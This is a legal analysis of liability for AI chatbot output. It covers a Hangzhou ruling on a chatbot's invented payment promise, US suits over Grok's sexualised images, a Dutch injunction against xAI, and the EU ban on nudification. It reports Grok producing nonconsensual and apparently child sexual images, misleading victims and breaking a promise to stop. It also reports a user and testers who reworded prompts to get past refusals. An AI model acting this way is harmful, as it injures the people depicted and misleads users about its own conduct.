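In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered a claim by a chatbot's user rather than by someone the chatbot had described. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

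The court first held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding commitment, and nothing suggested that the company had meant to be bound by whatever its chatbot generated. Strict liability might have applied if the output were a product, but the court held that it was a service because generated text has no fixed purpose or quality standard by which to judge it defective, wrong information of this kind is not usually dangerous in itself, and providers have limited control over each answer. Liang therefore had to prove fault under the general rule in China's Civil Code.

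The court dismissed Liang's claim, and neither side appealed. The company had displayed warnings about errors and used common techniques to make answers more accurate, and the court did not require it to guarantee that each answer was true. Liang also failed to show that he had relied on the chatbot's answer and been harmed as a result. The court set a stricter standard for content that Chinese law prohibits outright, which providers must screen for and keep out of their chatbots' answers.

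## The US lawsuits over Grok's images on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is in a weaker position over the pictures its chatbot Grok made on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26 than Google is over its AI summaries, which Google can argue draw on other people's web pages. The only outside parties involved in making and posting Grok's pictures were the users who asked for them. xAI built the model, ran the Grok app and owned X, where the @grok account posted the pictures publicly in reply to those users.

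People shown in the pictures filed two lawsuits in January 2026. The influencer Ashley St. Clair filed one, and the other is a proposed class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. As of early December, no judge appears to have ruled in either case on Section 230 or on whether xAI is liable. Most of the rulings so far concern which court should hear the cases.

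### From the launch to the restrictions

From about August 2024, paying X users could tag @grok to have it create or edit images, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026). In August 2025 xAI added Grok Imagine, a picture and video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. The complaint says that xAI began letting all X users request images by tagging @grok on 24 December 2025. The Independent reports that X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December, and users were soon asking Grok to undress people in them.

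Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the flood of images from that post. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January a post from the @grok account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". That admission would help the plaintiffs much more if a person at xAI wrote it than if the model generated it in answer to a user.

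xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January (9 January in some reports) it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and @grok began sending other users a link to the subscription page. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood.

Accounts differ on how much the second step achieved. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a worldwide block on altering photographs in this way and a block on newly generated pictures that applied only where they were illegal. The class complaint says the change reduced the problem in Britain but not in the United States. *Defective by Design?*, a law-review article by Baldocchi, says the Associated Press found that a free account in California could still make such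 images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people. The disagreement matters because the plaintiffs want an injunction, and a court has less reason to grant one if xAI has already stopped the conduct.

### How many images

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

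CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted publicly on X in that period, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). An OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be sexualised, to be photorealistic and to show a minor. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people then checked the images the model had flagged as showing a child. The Decoder reports that this process found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, and 101 that probably showed children. CCDH used these counts to estimate totals for all 4.6 million images.

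Because the sample is large, the 3 million figure has a margin of sampling error of only about 1% either way. The figure for children is based on just 101 images, so its margin is proportionally wider, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person that was explicitly sexual or showed them in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. It also can't show who consented. Baldocchi cites an analysis by the AI-detection company Copyleaks, which believes the trend began with adult performers asking Grok for sexual images of themselves. Musk's bikini picture would probably count too. The estimate for children may be too low, because people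 checked only what the model had flagged, and any child the model mistook for an adult stayed in the adult total. The estimate also excludes pictures that users made in the Grok app and kept to themselves.

Two other counts suggest the general scale is right. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of that group, so women in minimal clothing accounted for about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

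None of these counts gives the number of people who could sue. A claimant has to be a real person who did not agree to the picture, and one person may appear in dozens of pictures. The class complaint quotes the estimates in the millions but alleges only "hundreds" of class members.

### Generating, posting and hosting

The complaint alleges that Grok "created and disseminated" deepfakes and that X was slow to take them down. The law treats these as different acts. Suppose the man in the earlier example tags @grok under a photograph that his former colleague posted on X. xAI's model generates the altered picture, and the @grok account posts it. A stranger then saves the picture and uploads it from his own account, and X hosts that upload.

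| Act | Claims that fit it best | xAI's position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the picture | Design defect, negligence | Uncertain, because the user asked for it but the model made it |
| Posting it from @grok | Defamation, misuse of her likeness | Weak, because the post comes from the company's own account |
| Hosting the stranger's upload | Few private claims; a federal duty to remove some images | Strong, because someone else provided the post |

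Claims about generating a picture, such as the claim that Grok is defective because it will undress anyone, apply whether the picture goes to one user or to the whole site. To keep its immunity for generating the picture, xAI would have to persuade a court that the user supplied everything that made it unlawful.

Unlike the private nudification app in the first example, Grok posted the picture publicly. Defamation requires publication, and the company's own account published the picture to anyone who looked. xAI could argue that the user was the real author and @grok only delivered the result. The ruling in *Bouck*, which treated text generated by Meta's advertising tool as Meta's own creation, weighs against that argument. xAI also chose to have Grok post publicly when it could have sent the picture privately to the person who asked for it. The picture would still have been created, but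 it would not have appeared on the woman's own page of replies.

X is in the same position as any other social network with regard to the stranger's upload. The class complaint mentions that NBC News found many sexual deepfakes on X in 2023, before Grok existed, including a clip with more than 21 million views. It does not seek damages for those deepfakes but uses them as evidence that xAI should have foreseen what people would do with an image editor on X. Its allegation about removal is also about Grok's own posts, which it says Grok should have been able to delete when the person shown asked.

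The Take It Down Act, a federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. But platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, four months after Grok's images flooded X. The Act covers nudity and sexually explicit images, so many of the bikini pictures may fall outside it. Baldocchi notes that it also gives victims no right to damages. Slow removal was still a problem. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, and according to Engadget, some images remained reachable through a direct link after X removed the post.

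### St. Clair v. xAI

St. Clair, who is the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her at users' request, including one that showed her as a child. She says that she objected, that Grok promised to stop, and that many more images followed while X cut off her account's income. The promise may have little legal weight because, as the Hangzhou court found, a chatbot can generate a promise that nobody at the company has approved. Her objection is more useful because it could help show that xAI knew about the images, if a court accepts that a company knows about messages that only its software has processed.

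She mainly claims that Grok is a defective product. According to Baldocchi, New York law requires her to show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury. A jury weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. This theory focuses on what xAI decided before any user typed a request. xAI could still argue that Grok is a service, not a product, or that the users caused the harm. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects companies that offer generative AI, although Baldocchi writes as though it already does.

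Much depends on whether the jury weighs Grok as a whole, which has plenty of lawful uses, or only its ability to undress a stranger in publicly posted images, which has almost none. St. Clair will therefore want to define the design narrowly. The January restrictions suggest that a safer design was possible, but the federal rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective. St. Clair could use the restrictions to show that a safer design was feasible only if xAI disputes that.

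No court has ruled on these questions, because the parties have been arguing over where to hold the case. xAI moved the suit to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas on the same day, claiming that her New York suit broke X's terms of service, which direct users to courts in northern Texas. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms don't apply because her suit is about images made of her without her consent, not her own use of X.

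Unlike the woman in the earlier example, many of the people in Grok's pictures had X accounts, because they had posted the original photographs there themselves. Putting Grok inside a social network made xAI easier to blame, but it also gave the company a contract with many of the people who now want to sue it.

St. Clair has lost the main rulings so far. In January a federal judge in New York refused her an immediate order against xAI, although he told the company to explain why she should not get one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). He also asked why the case did not belong in Texas. By July he had decided to transfer it there, and he refused to pause the transfer while St. Clair asked a federal appeals court to step in, because he thought her petition unlikely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case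 Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

St Clair has also asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's suit against her, which she calls "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August, xAI asked the court to let the suit proceed.

### The class action

The first plaintiff in the class action, a South Carolina woman suing as Jane Doe, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day. X at first refused to remove it, then did so on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it responded that it could not make images. She lost about five hours of unpaid work dealing with the picture.

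Her lawyers filed the complaint in federal court in San José on 23 January. It makes eleven claims against xAI. The first is design defect, with manufacturing defect as an alternative. The others are negligence, public nuisance, defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unfair competition and four claims about privacy or the use of her likeness.

The design claim is the most developed. The complaint lists safeguards that it says other companies use:

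- removing sexual material from the training data
- hiring outside experts to try to get past the protections before release
- screening users' prompts
- giving the model standing instructions against sexual deepfakes
- checking each finished image before the user sees it

For most of these safeguards, the complaint's evidence that xAI lacked them or used them badly is that the pictures appeared. That is weak evidence, because filters can miss images even when used properly. The complaint's best direct evidence is a set of instructions xAI published for Grok, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a rule elsewhere did so. But DeepLearning.AI's article reports that Grok usually refused to generate nudes and agreed to show people in revealing clothes. If so, xAI had a safeguard against nudity, and the dispute is about whether it was reasonable to block only nudity when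 the person in the picture had not consented.

The likeness claims are difficult for a different reason, because Doe must show that xAI used her image for its own commercial benefit. The complaint describes the period before 8 January as a free trial that led people to subscribe, at prices from $8 a month on X to $300 for the most expensive Grok plan. Her picture dates from that period, but the complaint identifies nobody who subscribed because of it. The claims are still attractive to her lawyers because a California statute awards at least $750 a person, which is probably far more than her lost wages.

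The falsehood alleged in the defamation claim is that she posed for the picture or posted it herself. According to the complaint, nothing on the image marked it as AI-generated. A reader who saw it below a user's request to @grok could probably tell where it came from, much as the journalist in *Walters* could tell that ChatGPT's story was wrong, but someone who received only a saved copy could not. The manufacturing defect claim looks weakest, because such a claim normally concerns a single item that departed from its design, and Grok seems to have worked the same way for everyone.

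By July the case had four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Two more X users had joined, one of them a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. The fourth is not alleged to use X at all. She says that a family member used Grok to turn pictures of her as a child into sexual ones, and those images never appeared on X. Her claim is therefore almost purely about generation. The class as first defined covers only people in images that Grok both created and disseminated, which would leave her out. (Lieff Cabraser, another law firm, is bringing a separate class action for minors against xAI and the model developer Stability AI.)

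xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the case to Texas, and to pause it while related criminal proceedings continue. It said that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and that it had changed the terms in the middle of the lawsuit. They added that the man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions. Goldman, the legal scholar who criticised part of the *Bouck* ruling, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on the issue and that the exact layout of the screen matters a great deal. He also called X's choice of courts a form of "judge shopping", because the company's headquarters lie outside the district it picked.

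In August another judge in the same California district, Beth Labson Freeman, ruled against xAI on a similar point in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a case about a Grok user's privacy claims. She held that xAI's terms had not been conspicuous enough for the user to have agreed to them, according to PPC Land.

Pitts has so far mostly ruled for the plaintiffs. On 30 July he let them keep their pseudonyms because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In late September he refused to transfer or pause the case (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). So the class action stays in California while St. Clair's suit is headed to Texas, and courts in two federal circuits may decide whether xAI has immunity for Grok's images. If Pitts denies immunity, xAI will usually have to wait until the end of the case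 to appeal, under the Ninth Circuit's August ruling against Meta.

### What states and cities have done

On 23 January, the day of the class complaint, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. According to Baldocchi, they represented 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. They described "immeasurable harm" to the people shown and reminded xAI of its duty to obey the law. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that two more states joined later. A letter like this makes it hard for a company to say later that nobody had warned it, though it does not oblige the company to do anything.

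California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and on 16 January sent xAI a demand to stop producing explicit images of children and to remove them. Baltimore has sued under consumer protection law, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Such laws govern how a business treats the public, so the city may not have to prove what happened to each person pictured. Its residents' agreements with X would not ordinarily force the city to sue in Texas either. A Dutch court has ordered xAI to stop making the images, but no American court appears to have done so.

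The Senate responded on 13 January by passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes recover between $150,000 and $250,000, and sent it to the House. Baldocchi describes the bill as aimed at individuals who knowingly produce, request or distribute the images. That description applies more clearly to the user who types the request than to a company whose software made the picture without any employee seeing it.

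### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he used Grok to make CSAM and sexual images of people who had not consented. He also faces criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web reported it. The case is probably the first that an AI developer has brought against a user over how he used its product, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. In the nearest precedent, a 2024 suit by Microsoft, the defendants had allegedly stolen access keys and hacked an image generator, whereas there is no evidence that Harwood hacked anything.

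xAI's complaint begins with a post by Musk from January, in which he said that people who make illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who upload it. The comparison suits xAI. It treats the user as the source of the picture and the company as something like a forum host, although a host does not make the picture.

xAI's contract claim rests on its terms, which forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children. xAI says that Harwood did both, and it wants damages and a permanent ban. It also relies on an indemnity in the terms that covers legal fees and other people's claims over what a user does with Grok. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports no sign that Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI. If they haven't, there may be nothing to reimburse yet.

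xAI must also show that Harwood agreed to the terms. *Skaggs* shows that a court may not take this for granted, although a judge in Texas need not follow that decision. The indemnity may also be too vague. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that one party to a contract must pay for the other's negligence only if the contract specifically states this. The clause that Techdirt quotes covers "any and all claims" but does not mention negligence by xAI. If Texas law applies, xAI might be unable to pass on the cost of a claim that it had designed Grok carelessly.

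xAI's more important argument, for its other cases, is that Harwood defeated the safeguards. It says that he opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts. Grok refused, and he kept changing the wording until he got what he wanted. If that is true, it supports the view that a determined wrongdoer, and not the product, caused the harm. xAI adds that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

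The refusals can also count against xAI, because they suggest that its system had detected what Harwood wanted and then went on accepting requests from him. xAI could have suspended each account after a few refusals. The false identities would have made this harder, so it matters how many refusals each account received before Grok complied. Similarly, the enforcement figures do not show how often Grok refused and how often it produced the image first.

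xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", which echoes the language courts use under Section 230. Techdirt objects that xAI built and promoted the tool, and that Musk treated undressing people with it as a joke. The objection carries some weight because the article's author has long argued that users, and not platforms, should answer for what users do. He does not excuse Harwood, if the allegations are true. A court could likewise find both of them at fault, and a victim's claim against xAI would then depend on how the relevant state divides blame between a deliberate wrongdoer and a careless company.

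Even a complete win against Harwood would be of limited use to xAI in the class action. Harwood allegedly had to disguise his requests and try repeatedly. According to Jane Doe's complaint, users got images of her and many others in bikinis by tagging @grok and asking in plain words.

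## The Dutch injunction against Grok and EU law

A Dutch foundation won an order against xAI within five weeks of asking for a hearing, while people shown in Grok's pictures were arguing with the company about which American court should hear their cases. In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), Judge E.A. Messer prohibited xAI from making or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing CSAM in the country. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, this was the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content.

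Messer awarded no damages, because the foundation had not asked for any, and left open whether xAI is liable for the pictures. A court can grant an injunction without deciding liability for damages because the two serve different purposes. To get damages, a claimant has to connect a wrongful act to a loss that has already happened, and usually has to prove fault. An injunction concerns future conduct, so a court can grant one before anyone has suffered a measurable loss, and can direct it at whoever is able to prevent the wrong.

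### A foundation sues three companies

The claimant, Offlimits, began in 1995 as a hotline for reports of CSAM and now also runs a helpline for victims of online abuse. The helpline received more than 12,000 requests for help in 2025, over 9,000 of them about sexual images, according to Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026). Hundreds of reports that year concerned images edited or generated with AI.

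Offlimits is also a "trusted flagger" under the EU's Digital Services Act, so platforms must act on its reports of illegal content. This doesn't help when only the user who requested a picture has seen it. Jahangir reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly.

It sued xAI, X Corp. (an American company) and X Internet Unlimited Company (the Irish company that runs X in Europe). It used summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge gives a provisional ruling on an urgent matter after a short exchange of documents and a hearing. The judge decides what is plausible on that evidence, and a court may disagree after a full trial.

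Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests. Because Offlimits has a non-profit purpose and sought no damages, it didn't have to name any victims or show how many it represented. The clause in X's terms that requires users to bring disputes in Texas, which has taken up much of the American litigation, plays no part in the judgment.

Messer's power to hear the case came partly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It allows people to sue a "controller" (the party that decides why and how to process personal data) in the country where they live. This part of the reasoning is weak on one point, because Messer treated Offlimits as the person whose data were at stake, although a foundation has no personal data of its own.

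### Data protection law and general tort law

The ban on undressing real people is based on the GDPR. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company that alters it is processing that data, which requires a lawful basis such as consent. xAI did not dispute that Grok had processed the personal data of a man in one of Offlimits' test videos.

This ground suits on-request generation unusually well because the breach happens when the software processes the photograph. The woman in the earlier example would not have to show that her former colleague sent the picture to anyone, as an offence of distribution would require, or that anyone believed it was real.

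In a full trial, xAI might still dispute that it is the controller. The judge took it to be the controller because its European privacy policy names it as the controller of "your personal information". "Your" presumably refers to a Grok user reading the policy, but the woman in the photograph may never have used Grok. xAI could argue that the user decided what to do with her picture and that xAI only carried out the instruction. Its control over what Grok can do would count against that argument.

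Data protection law does not cover CSAM that depicts an invented child, because such a child has no personal data. For CSAM the judge therefore relied on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general rule on wrongful acts. It covers breaches of statutes and of other people's rights, and conduct that violates unwritten standards of proper behaviour in society. The judge held that generating CSAM, or enabling others to generate it, violates those standards.

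In this part of the ruling, Messer found it plausible that the companies were contributing to a climate of abusive behaviour online, and so damaging the interests of the people Offlimits represents. That was enough to order the companies to stop, but it would be a poor basis for damages because the harm is diffuse and it is hard to say how much any one person has lost.

### The tests of 9 March

The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the dispute was over whether their safeguards worked. They told the court that new filters had made it impossible to obtain CSAM from Grok since 4 January, and that stricter safeguards had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing since 20 January. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still produce either kind of material.

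Offlimits met the lawyers on 9 March and tested Grok again that day. It used a photograph of a real man to obtain a sexualised video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. Offlimits also obtained images of a girl it described as about 14.

The judge provisionally considered the video a breach of the man's privacy and data protection rights. One of the images of the girl was clearly sexualised but not explicitly nude, and her age could not be established because she was fictional. Messer left the legal status of that image open and reasoned that users could evidently push the limits of what Grok would generate. The ban on CSAM therefore rests on doubt about the safeguards, without a finding that any particular test image was illegal.

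The companies' statements added to the doubt. They claimed that Grok could not generate CSAM, but also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They described safeguards for Grok on X and on its website, but apparently none for the separate Grok app. They had also not tested requests that specified a child's age, because such tests are illegal. Any company would face that constraint, but the judge was right that the lack of testing is hard to reconcile with the claim that such requests always fail.

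The companies had repeated Offlimits' prompts on X, where Grok refused them. Messer did not think this removed the doubt. An image generator can respond differently to the same request, and a refusal on X is weak evidence of how the app would respond.

Messer wrote that the companies' categorical denial came on the same day as the successful test, but the judgment's own chronology dates the letter containing the denial three days earlier. This slip hardly affects the result, since the companies maintained the denial at the hearing.

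Offlimits had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, and the companies then had to dispel it. Offlimits had an easier task than Walters did against OpenAI, because it did not have to show what a more careful company would have done.

### Paragraph 4.21

The companies' main legal defence was that the user generates the image and uses Grok only as a tool. xAI made much the same argument in its American suit against Terry Harwood. Messer addressed it in one paragraph, 4.21.

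The paragraph does not reject the description of Grok as a tool. Messer held that a court can order xAI to act even if it is not liable. xAI was the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images because it was "an internet intermediary with control over the functionalities of Grok". The injunction could therefore stand whether or not xAI is independently liable for the images alongside the users who request them.

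This is close to the economists' argument for putting the burden on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply. xAI can change a filter once for all users, while a court would have to find and restrain them one at a time. The reasoning would also cover an API provider, but would be much harder to apply to a releaser, who cannot change copies that others have already downloaded.

How far the judge left liability open is debatable. In the preceding paragraph of the ruling, Messer found it plausible that the companies were contributing to online abuse "unlawfully and culpably". The Dutch original, *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026), uses *toerekenbaar* for "culpably", which means that the law attributes the wrong to the person who committed it. To get damages in Dutch tort law, a claimant must establish attribution, among other things. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam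 District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also reads the ruling as finding that the companies contributed to illegal behaviour by failing to put sufficient safeguards in place.

The two paragraphs are consistent if xAI's own wrong was offering the function without effective safeguards, and the open question is whether xAI is also liable for each picture as if it had made it. A victim suing for damages could quote the finding about xAI's contribution, but that finding is provisional and would not bind the court in a full trial.

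### What each company must do

| Company | Role | What the order forbids |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Develops and runs Grok | Making or distributing sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and making, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing CSAM in the Netherlands |
| X Corp. | Runs X outside Europe | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people who live in the Netherlands |
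| X Internet Unlimited Company | Runs X in the European Economic Area and Britain | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaches either ban |

The orders require the two X companies to take Grok off the platform if xAI breaks its ban, which goes well beyond deleting a picture after a complaint. Messer justified this by pointing to the close integration of the services, which lets users move between them in a click to edit an image and share it. The X companies had also not shown that X was any better at stopping the distribution of unlawful images than Grok was at stopping their creation.

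The order against X Corp. is narrower because the company offers no services in the Netherlands. If X Corp. helps to spread abroad an image that digitally undresses a Dutch resident, a Dutch court can still act because the harm reaches her at home. Messer found no such connection to the Netherlands when images of fictional children circulate outside the country.

Each company must also confirm in writing that it has complied and explain how. A company that disobeys owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million per company and €30 million for all three.

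The standard is severe if a court reads it literally, because a single successful request could count as a breach and the companies say that perfect prevention is impossible. Messer answered that the companies will owe no penalty if they make such images impossible, as they claim to have done. A court that later decides whether a penalty is due may read the standard less literally.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ruling applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. This is roughly right in practice but overstates the law. An undressing image of a woman in Texas, made for a user in Texas, does not breach the order. But xAI can't tell from a face whether someone lives in the Netherlands, so the safest way to comply is to block such images everywhere.

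The order took effect immediately, and an appeal would not by itself have suspended it. The companies had four weeks to appeal under Dutch procedure. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of an appeal or of Offlimits collecting a penalty. The lack of reports does not show that Grok has complied, because someone must discover a breach and claim the penalty before it can be collected.

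### Whether a generated image fits the hosting safe harbour

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content unless the host learns of it and fails to remove it. This safe harbour covers only information that a user provides and asks the service to store. It is based on the assumption that the host did not create the information and usually does not know what it contains.

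The man's original photograph of his former colleague fits this description when he uploads it to Grok. The altered picture does not fit easily, because he asked for it but did not provide it. The service he used was also image generation, and storage was at most a side effect.

xAI could reply that he supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that everything in between was automatic. The EU's Court of Justice has protected services whose handling of users' content is neutral, technical and automatic. But those services handled material that users already had, whereas the man did not have a nude picture of his colleague until Grok made one. The preamble to the Act also says that the safe harbour is unavailable for information the service itself provides. The Munich court's decision to treat AI Overviews as Google's own content points the same way, although that case was about text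 and Google has said it will appeal.

Copies in a user's saved history are less clear, because the service stores them for the user but its own software made them. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either question.

Data protection law may make the safe harbour less useful to xAI in any case. *Russmedia* (2025) concerned a fake advertisement that a user posted on an online marketplace, presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace could not use the previous version of the hosting safe harbour to escape its own duties under the GDPR. If a marketplace can't escape those duties for an advertisement that someone else wrote, a company that generates the picture itself has a weaker case.

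A host that qualifies for the safe harbour can still face an injunction. Article 6 exempts it from liability but expressly allows courts and authorities to order it to end or prevent an infringement. EU copyright law has taken the same approach since 2001, on the ground that intermediaries are often best placed to stop infringements by others. American courts have generally read Section 230 as barring injunctions as well as damages.

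This explains why Messer could call xAI an intermediary and still rule against it. Article 6 permits the order if xAI is a host, and xAI has no safe harbour if it isn't. Messer did not decide whether xAI is a host, since the judgment mentions the Digital Services Act only in describing a European Commission investigation. A court hearing a claim for damages would probably have to decide that question.

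The label "intermediary" gives xAI one possible argument. Article 8 of the Act forbids governments and courts from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. xAI presumably has to screen every image request or every finished image to obey the Dutch order, and it could argue that this is general monitoring. Offlimits could answer that checking its own model's output is different from monitoring what other people have stored.

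### The Commission's investigation of X

The Digital Services Act also imposes duties that do not depend on who made a picture. Very large online platforms, including X, must assess the risks their services create and take measures to reduce them. They must do so every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's features to its European users. The judgment quotes the Commission's view that the risks "appear to have materialised, exposing EU citizens to serious harm". The Commission could find a breach if X failed to consider beforehand what people would do with the feature, without having to establish whether a user or xAI was the author of any image.

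There is some evidence that X did not consider it. None of X's three published annual risk reports mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread on X as a low risk. The sections on protecting minors mostly deal with checking users' ages and keeping children off the platform, which would not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

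X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the services that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to include. Messer's description of how easily users move between the two supports her conclusion, at least for Grok's features inside X. It supports her conclusion less when someone uses only the separate app and never posts the result.

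Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began, and the Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings about Grok. That day, the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in a case it had opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can now inspect the file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before making a final decision. If X's case takes as long to reach preliminary findings, they would come in late 2028.

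The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, much more than the Dutch penalty. Those fines do not compensate the people in the pictures, who would need to bring their own claims under national tort law, the GDPR's right to compensation or the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

### The AI Act's ban on nudification systems

The EU has also banned nudification systems directly. Neither the original AI Act of 2024 nor the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend it mentioned them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each added a ban in March 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final text, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

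The regulation adds two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous consent. The other concerns CSAM, with an exception where national law recognises a right to make the material.

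Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether free or paid. A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, as with an app sold for undressing people. It also breaks the ban if the system's design, training or functions make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

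Grok is a general-purpose system, so xAI's position under the AI Act's ban depends mostly on its safeguards. A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban each time a determined user gets past them. The Dutch order is stricter because it prohibits the output itself. It may also cover more pictures of adults, because it applies to sexual images of people who are "partially" undressed. The AI Act's ban applies only if an image shows intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, so many of the bikini pictures from January would probably fall outside it.

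A "deployer", meaning someone who uses an AI system in the course of their work, breaks the ban only by using the system for the specific purpose of making such material. A company that offers its staff a general image editor therefore does not break the ban just because one employee misuses it. The man in the earlier example is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Whether he has committed an offence depends on national criminal law.

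The ban applies most clearly to wrapper apps, because the operator of a nudification app is its provider even if another company built the model. It applies less clearly to releasers, because it covers AI systems, and downloadable parameters without an interface are arguably a model and not yet a system. If a releaser's product does count as a system, a free, open-source licence would not exempt it, since the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may clarify when a model counts as a system.

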